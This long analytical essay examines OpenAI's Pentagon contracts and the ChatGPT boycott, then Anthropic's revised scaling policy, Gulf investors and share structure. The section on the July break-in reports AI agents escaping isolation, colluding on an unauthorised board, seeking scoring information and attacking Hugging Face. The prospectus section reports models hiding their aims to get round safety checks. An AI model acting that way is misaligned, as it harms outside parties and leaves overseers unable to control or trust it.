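According to OpenAI employees cited by TechRadar, the Pentagon used the company's models even while the old ban was in force. It got them through Microsoft, which had a licence to sell them under its own policies.

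In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes military hardware and software. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drones so that the military could "detect, assess and respond to" airborne threats in real time, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The stated aim, protecting American and allied troops, was defensive, but responding to a drone can mean shooting it down, so the project came close to OpenAI's remaining ban on weapons.

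In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) described mostly office work, such as improving health care for service members and analysing purchasing data, along with cyber defence. The Pentagon's description also included frontline "warfighting". An OpenAI official said that every use had to comply with company policies, which still prohibited developing or using weapons.

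The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it awarded the contract, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The contract's $200 million ceiling was 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time, which TechSpot reported had risen from $5.5 billion to $10 billion in about six months. The compute commitments Altman described that November were about 7,000 times the ceiling.

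OpenAI therefore didn't need the money to stay at the frontier. It may have hoped for larger contracts later, since it launched a government sales programme the same day. It also wanted good relations with Washington, which Altman called critical for the next couple of years.

### The agreement of February 2026

OpenAI announced the classified agreement on February 27, 2026. Anthropic had refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* puts Altman's announcement a few hours after that order. He had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week.

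In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Kahn (2026) reports that Altman admitted the deal was "definitely rushed". Altman said he wanted to calm a dispute that could hurt the whole industry and had raised the prospect of the government nationalising a lab or forcing it to supply its technology. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and opposed the sanctions on Anthropic. Altman also said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government.

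OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets out three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, assign security-cleared staff to the work, and keep its own safety systems, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests and can block them. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

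The first published wording did not satisfy critics of surveillance, and on March 2 OpenAI announced two additions. The first is that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The second extends this ban to "deliberate" tracking or monitoring with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that Defense Department intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the service.

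Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that public pressure produced these changes, pointing to the staff letter and the boycott. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman conceded the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's critics got new contract language within three days, whereas Google's staff got no binding concession from the company's later agreement.

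The deal gave OpenAI only a brief advantage over its competitors. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. OpenAI also remained subject to government control despite its cooperation, and in June it had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

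### Two readings of the same words

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says that the contract fixes these rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. Kahn reports that Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who later examined Google's terms, wrote on X that the published wording doesn't require the Pentagon to keep following its current weapons policy. He thought the wording did seem to bind the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* doubts that courts would read the contract as fixing the rules at signing.

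OpenAI's technical argument is stronger. A fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, and the agreement covers only models in the cloud. But an officer could still ask a cloud model to rank targets for a person to approve, and none of the three red lines clearly forbids that. In 2025 OpenAI said its policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Ranking targets is hard to reconcile with that promise, which appears to have narrowed even if OpenAI keeps every red line.

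The dispute over surveillance began with the data about Americans that companies sell. US agencies can lawfully buy large amounts of it, as Fortune (2026) explains, so a contract that permits all lawful uses might allow a model to analyse it. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told a questioner that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) called this false and cited Senator Ron Wyden, who said the Pentagon had bought and analysed Americans' location and browsing data for years.

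The March 2 additions mention purchased data, so they appear to forbid something the law allows, which is an improvement on the first version. Critics think the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" undo much of that improvement. Intelligence agencies collect information on Americans while monitoring foreigners, call this collection incidental, and consider it lawful. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable collection.

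Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling files on private citizens as surveillance. He also did not believe that the contract excluded the NSA. Carson is not a neutral witness, because he co-founded a campaign fund that gets some of its money from Anthropic. Nobody can check his suspicions without the full text of the contract, and OpenAI says that government rules prevent it from publishing a contract for a classified system.

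The right to end the contract is a weak protection, because OpenAI would use it only after the Pentagon had broken the terms. Disputes over government contracts can take months or years, and the usual remedy is money. Tillipman therefore thinks the safety systems may be the most meaningful limit, since they can block a request when an officer makes it. It is unclear what happens if they block something lawful. OpenAI claims full discretion over them, but in a January strategy memo the Pentagon told officials to use models free of company policies that may limit lawful military uses.

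Altman told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped the government would want OpenAI's models enough to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". But he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If he is right, OpenAI can keep its limits only while its models are better than those of a more compliant rival.

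OpenAI also argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal. It said other labs had relaxed their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Mowshowitz disputes the comparison in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writing that Anthropic's contract set explicit limits and that its classified version of Claude had classifiers and engineers who could monitor requests.

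### What the released papers add

A lawsuit by The Intercept made some of the contract papers public in September 2026. One version called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, shows OpenAI agreeing to an expanded version with the same number. OpenAI says the clause came from a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the clause before signing the final contract.

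The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then within hours asked Biddle to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it. OpenAI may well be right about the final text. But even if it is, the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, so the company's control over its safety systems was under pressure from the start.

An amendment dated February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". They could give the company a much better view of how officers use its models than a cloud supplier normally has. But they are also there to help the military use the system, so they may find it hard to inspect how it is used. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight".

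The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section. However, the government had not yet released the two companies' contracts for classified networks, as Biddle notes, and those may contain one, so its absence from the released papers is little evidence that OpenAI got better terms.

### The boycott and its size

A campaign called QuitGPT was asking people to leave ChatGPT before OpenAI made its classified deal with the Pentagon. Its organisers objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the immigration agency ICE's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applications. They claimed about 17,000 pledges before the deal, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The deal then gave the campaign a much larger audience.

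By early March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). The claim soon rose to 2.5 million, but FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported that this included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had been users who left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. *Raving Against the Machine*, in the newsletter psstpsst, later reported over four million cancelled subscriptions. That number probably comes from the same kind of count, so it is a poor guide to how many paying customers left.

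The analytics company Sensor Tower offers better evidence. It estimates that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before. Uninstalls then averaged three times their earlier level through March 3, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews rose 775% on February 28.

| Change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
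|---|---|---|
| US downloads, February 28 | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, February 28 | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, March 1 | −5% | +8% |
| Worldwide daily users, March 2 | +3% | +10% |

Claude rose from 124th in Apple's US App Store on January 28 to first on February 28, and stayed there for at least four days. On March 2 Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on February 27 and by another 25% the next day.

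These percentages make OpenAI's loss look larger than it was. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, and an app can have four times its usual number for a day and still keep nearly all its users. ChatGPT's daily users in the US were only 2% below the previous week's level, which suggests that much of the weekend fall was the usual drop when people are not working or studying. ChatGPT's worldwide mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's.

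This boycott was easier to join than the one against Dow, but users could also easily return. Sensor Tower's published figures end on March 3, too early to show how many people came back. YouGov's 2026 survey still found ChatGPT well ahead of its competitors among American users.

Revenue also suggests that any lasting damage was small. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Anthropic's sales for the July to September quarter were about $68 billion annualised, which would leave OpenAI with roughly $32 billion or more. In November 2025 Altman had expected OpenAI to end that year just above $20 billion. OpenAI's income clearly did not collapse, though it might have grown faster without the boycott.

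### Letters and resignations

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter in support of Anthropic's position, most of them before OpenAI announced its agreement. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, then publicly criticised the company for accepting all lawful uses and adding what he called "window dressing". Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, defended the deal and thought Anthropic had expected too much from contract language. He accepted that suppliers would always be partly at the mercy of the Pentagon's interpretation, which is the critics' main complaint.

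Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March 2026 over the agreement. She said the company had not thought hard enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy before announcing it. There are no public figures on how many others left quietly or turned down jobs because of the agreement, and OpenAI had already lost several prominent safety researchers for reasons unrelated to the military.

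### Commercial pressure before defence money

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute over four years to its Superalignment team, which was working on how to control superhuman AI. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

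OpenAI had promised a share of the compute it had in 2023, so the promise would have taken up a smaller part of its fast-growing total each year. OpenAI said other research teams would continue the work, but it has not published figures showing whether those teams got as much compute as it had promised.

Defence income can't explain the broken promise. OpenAI closed the team seven months before the Anduril partnership and more than a year before its first large Pentagon contract. It had deleted its military ban four months before the closure, but still had hardly any defence revenue. When Leike resigned, he blamed ordinary commercial priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

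Investors were also the main reason OpenAI changed its corporate form. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could raise private money but capped investors' returns. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose.

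The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept some of its power. It retained about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, while Microsoft received about 27%. OpenAI had earlier planned to take control away from the nonprofit, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The foundation can therefore still restrain the company if the foundation's own directors are willing to, but most of them also sit on the company's board and would often have to overrule their own decisions.

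The pressure on OpenAI came from its investors, whose terms involved far more money than the Pentagon's initial $2 million. Reuters reported that those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, could cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI missed a deadline at the end of 2025.

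Commercial pressure therefore came first, and it may have pushed OpenAI towards the military as well. A company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute needs every large customer and would struggle with a hostile government. In that case the military contracts and the weaker safety commitments have a common cause, and refusing defence work would have done little to prevent OpenAI from disbanding the Superalignment team.

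### The July break-in and the states' lawsuits

OpenAI's safety reputation also suffered in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the test was scored.

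The company also faces lawsuits over its consumer products, and none of these suits depends on the Pentagon contract. Tech Policy Press reported that Florida sued in June and eight more states followed in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued in November over the July break-in, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

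The order of events helps separate some of the effects of the military deal from those of the break-in. The uninstalls of late February followed the deal within a day and came months before the break-in, so the deal almost certainly caused most of them. In Morning Consult's figures, which also predate the break-in, OpenAI's net trust fell by only 2.2 points in the year to April 2026, a period that included both the deal and the boycott.

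Polls taken after July can't isolate the effect of military work in the same way. In the August CNBC and Generation Lab survey of young Americans, roughly 70% distrusted Altman, but even more distrusted Amodei, whose company had refused the Pentagon's terms. If the military agreement had been the main reason for distrust, Altman should have done worse than Amodei.

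## Anthropic's pause pledge, its investors and its stock-market listing

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing new models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, on the grounds that pausing alone could make the world less safe if its competitors carried on. As with OpenAI's Superalignment team, military money had little to do with the broken commitment. In November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

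### The policy of 2023

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for dangers that its models did not yet pose. The policy made what Anthropic (2026) describes as "if-then" commitments, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need filters to block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

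Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet say what much stronger models would need. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time. It later said publicly that the policy committed it not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

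The pledge also had an escape clause, in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, describes how the clause widened. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if even one other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic also promised to press the US government for regulation.

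The policy changed what the company built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers, and it began using the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says the work moved faster because staff treated the safeguards as launch requirements.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the total risk of catastrophe depends on several developers, but that the old policy committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe whatever the others did. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it would take regardless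 of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to the second set on its own.

The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected to face the dilemma.

The company added two practical reasons: the thresholds had turned out to be hard to measure, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that nobody can currently protect model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the point of the policy.

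Anthropic's argument is sound but leaves out how a pause might affect governments and other labs. Williams and Freund point out that stopping would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and could have pushed governments to act. In Gan's race model, when one lab slows down, its rivals do too, though by less. A pause by one company would probably achieve much less than a rule for all labs, but more than Anthropic's argument implies.

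### What the new policy promises

Anthropic committed to keeping its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what others do. It turned security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the industry. It also started publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which includes keeping complete records of its AI development and using AI to search them for sabotage. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its own progress.

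Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This is a real safeguard because it requires the consent of people outside management. But the board could remove the requirement, since it can amend the policy after consulting the trustees, without their consent.

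The nearest thing left to a pause pledge is an appendix on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out three cases:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions, and delay until it can.
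- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These cases leave out the most likely one, in which several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless or secretive. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

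According to Williams and Freund, the new policy changes Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because Anthropic once needed evidence of their recklessness before it could relax its safeguards and now needs evidence of their caution, or of its own lead, before it has to delay. The appendix concedes that the company will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

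The definition of "highly capable" is also demanding. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if computing power and better methods each normally triple a model's effective scale in a year, together they multiply it by 9, and the doubled pace would multiply it by 81. Version 3.4 adds that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help.

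Both promises of delay apply only beyond that threshold, as does the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making automated AI research the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company is trying to reach the point at which its own policy might require it to stop, so it will have a strong commercial interest in how it decides whether it has reached that point.

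### Which way the revisions went

The policy's own changelog, together with the GovAI analysis, makes it possible to check whether Anthropic tightened its rules as well as loosening them.

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider escape clause; up to six months between full tests instead of three | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that help states develop weapons |
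| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause pledge; stronger security becomes a recommendation | Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the promise to match cheap safeguards |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff see the unredacted Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction |

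Most of the tightening in the revisions concerns disclosure and procedure, while most of the loosening removed expensive requirements. The most awkward revision for the company is version 2.2, in which Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first had to meet that standard. It argued that the threats at that level did not warrant protection against insiders, because misuse was more likely to come from many people tricking the model than from one employee stealing it. That argument may be right, but a company that could not meet the standard in time would have made the same change.

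### Broken promise or honest revision

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0 of the policy, has defended it at length. He calls the move away from implied pauses its biggest change. As Williams and Freund summarise the case, the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky also stresses how much effort ASL-3 took, and says sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

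Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, mainly because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which in its view would have left it unable to do safety research. It could also have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. Instead, it dropped the pledge openly and published more about the risks. Williams and Freund preferred honesty about a constraint to a promise the company would not keep, and they had never thought a pause very likely.

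They still think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else. It could have guaranteed a minimum budget or headcount for the Roadmap's goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These commitments would be a small burden compared with a pause, so the collective-action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

Critics object that people had relied on the pledge. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an October 2023 essay by Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger, presented responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a practical way to get the pause that campaigners wanted. Researchers choosing an employer could reasonably have believed that Anthropic would stop if necessary. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct it. They report that some people now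 trust its other commitments less. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR, who read a draft of the new policy, told TIME that he understood the change but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

There is little evidence that Anthropic's conduct has drifted, because it did not lower any safeguard already in place. Its promises about future conduct have clearly changed, in a direction that suits its investors and customers. The Pentagon gained nothing obvious from the change. Anthropic published version 3.0 three days before the government ordered agencies to stop using its products, but that dispute was about how officials could use Claude. Anthropic seems to have been honest about the future in the revision, but less than honest earlier about how firm the original pledge was.

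The clearest test would come if Anthropic built a highly capable model well before anyone else. It could not then blame competitors, and its own policy would require it to delay until it had a strong argument for safety. Delaying and losing sales would be good evidence of honest revision. Drift would be the better explanation if Anthropic decided that the model fell just short of the threshold, or that a rival was closer than it looked.

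In April 2026 Anthropic held back the first Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that the founders cite this as their example of moving slower for safety. The decision probably cost the company some revenue, though it also brought a great deal of publicity, and selected organisations still got access. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it, since version 3.0 had removed its references to cyber operations. The episode shows that Anthropic can hold back a product voluntarily, but it gives little evidence of whether the company would follow its written rules.

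### What the frontier position bought

Anthropic's best claim to influence is that others copied its policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says much the same, and adds that some companies now use similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons.

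Not all of this needed a frontier model. ARC Evals, a nonprofit later renamed METR, had no large model of its own, but it helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and published its case for one in the same month that Anthropic published its policy. Governments also pushed companies to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and several of the 11 did so around that deadline, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. These two had little reason to compete with Anthropic on safety, but they had made the promise in Seoul.

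Anthropic's position at the frontier probably mattered more for the first few imitators. Anthropic published its framework three months before OpenAI and eight months before Google DeepMind. Both were competing with it for researchers, so its policy was harder for them to ignore than a nonprofit's proposal. Also, only a company with many customers and a model dangerous enough to need ASL-3 could show that the standard was practical. Anthropic says it met the standard at reasonable cost, which weakens any competitor's claim that it can't be done. A lab slightly behind the frontier might have shown the same thing a year later.

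The laws also copied the less demanding part of the policy. They require developers to create and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, but Anthropic does not list the pledge to stop among the requirements it says it inspired. Companies copied the policy's exceptions too. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its escape clause, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that others will now use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

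By its own account, Anthropic expected in 2023 that only people working with the strongest models could produce convincing proof of danger. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. Passing does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are already available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic concludes that its uncertainty made its public case weak, and that discussion of AI safety had so far made little progress in the federal government.

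That seriously weakens the argument that influence justifies racing. The company had the access it wanted, but frontier AI advanced so quickly that part of the company's evidence was out of date before it arrived.

### Gulf capital

Anthropic's dependence on investors first led it to change a different promise. In 2024 it refused Saudi money on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

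His main reason was the cost of staying at the frontier. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it substantially harder to keep up without access to that money. He also argued that competitors had already taken Gulf money and that Anthropic was at a disadvantage without it.

Amodei wanted purely financial investment. He still opposed building large data centres for training AI in the region, because an authoritarian government could seize or exploit them. He acknowledged that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give investors some soft power over the company. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without accepting other conditions, and refusing if investors asked for them.

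Anthropic then took money from two Gulf funds. It named the Qatar Investment Authority among the significant investors in a $13 billion round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of several firms that helped lead a $30 billion round in February 2026. Anthropic did not say how much either fund invested.

Anthropic probably did not need the Gulf funds, since by October 2026 it had used up only about $10 billion of the money it had raised. In July 2025, though, nobody could be sure that revenue would grow so quickly, and a large reserve also helps to persuade suppliers to sign long contracts for compute. Even so, other investors were eager to buy, and refusing the Gulf funds would more likely have lowered the price of Anthropic's shares slightly than made the company lose its place at the frontier.

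There is no public sign that the investment affected Anthropic's products or policies, but the memo is evidence of how the company reasons. Amodei gave up a limit because rivals had not kept it and the money was useful. Seven months later, Anthropic cited a similar reason for dropping the pause pledge.

### The listing and who has the votes

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. It sold them at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The offering totaled 980 million shares and about $81 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from the offering and a private sale held at the same time.

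Some of the buyers were also Anthropic's suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it to $10 billion, down from $20 billion. The chip company Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion. These companies profit from Anthropic's spending on compute and now also gain when its shares rise, so they would lose in both ways if Anthropic paused.

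Anthropic designed its shares to keep such investors from controlling it.

| Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| The seven co-founders, through a joint company (Class F) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | None from this share |
| Public investors and others (Class A) | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
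| Amazon, Google and other partners (Class N) | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| Employees other than the co-founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters only | None from these shares |

According to the prospectus, holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the rules for the founders' share, which Anthropic can't dilute below 50.1% by issuing new stock. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the joint company. An outside investor who wanted faster growth would therefore have to persuade the founders or wait for most of them to leave.

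Each founder also has a financial stake of about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has promised to give away 80% of this, which reduces the temptation to put profit first. But a higher share price also means more money for the causes they support. The charities that owned Compartamos had the same reason to see profit as part of their mission.

### The trust and how to overrule it

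Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stake in the company, is supposed to be beyond the influence of money. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a group of experts in AI and ethics whose power over the board would grow over time. A board can replace the chief executive, so in principle the trustees could install directors who would insist on a pause.

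In practice, the trustees' power is indirect and has been slow to take effect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, just before the listing. The trust therefore lacked the majority that its four seats would have given it. It had chosen three of the directors and others had chosen three, with the chief executive breaking ties.

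The trustees' backgrounds are another limitation. In October they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members are well placed to notice a financial or political mistake, but they would find it harder to contradict the company's researchers about whether a model was hiding its aims.

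Outsiders have also complained for years about shareholders' power over the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that called this power a "kill switch" in the hands of a supermajority of investors but still judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. loops examined the company's certificate of incorporation and found no way to override the trust without the trustees' consent, so the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

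After the listing, the founders and employees together appear able to overrule the trustees, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. This protects the trust against outside shareholders, who were the critics' main worry. It also means that the people who can override Anthropic's only financially disinterested body include those with the most personal wealth in its shares. Many of them joined because they feared AI, and they might well vote to defend a cautious decision, but nobody has yet seen them choose between caution and their own wealth.

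Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The share structure makes it unlikely that shareholders could force a release, but they could sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' pay and make it more expensive to raise money for compute. Anthropic could feel that pressure even if it won every shareholder vote, because its commitments fall due whether or not it has a new product to sell.

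### What the prospectus says about safety

A company must warn investors in its prospectus about anything that could hurt the business, and it can be sued for leaving something out. The prospectus is therefore a better guide than a blog post to what Anthropic's lawyers think could go wrong, though lawyers also tend to list every conceivable risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

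The filing contains unusually grave warnings. It says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so the company's ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline". Claude also writes much of the company's code and does a growing part of its safety research, so a model that misbehaved could undermine the work meant to catch it. The company doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accident.

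The founders told investors that they keep the option to move more slowly for safety, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. This warning would make it harder for shareholders to say they had been misled if the company delayed. Anthropic's legal form also allows it to weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. But an option to slow down is much weaker than a commitment to do so, and it fits the new scaling policy better than the old one.

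Mowshowitz thinks the filing makes Anthropic sound too much like an ordinary company, playing down both the danger and how much the company would give up to avoid it. If he is right, either the founders told investors less than they believe, or they are less willing to make sacrifices than their supporters assume. The second would be worse for the company's reputation, but even the first would be awkward for a lab that asks the public to take its warnings seriously.

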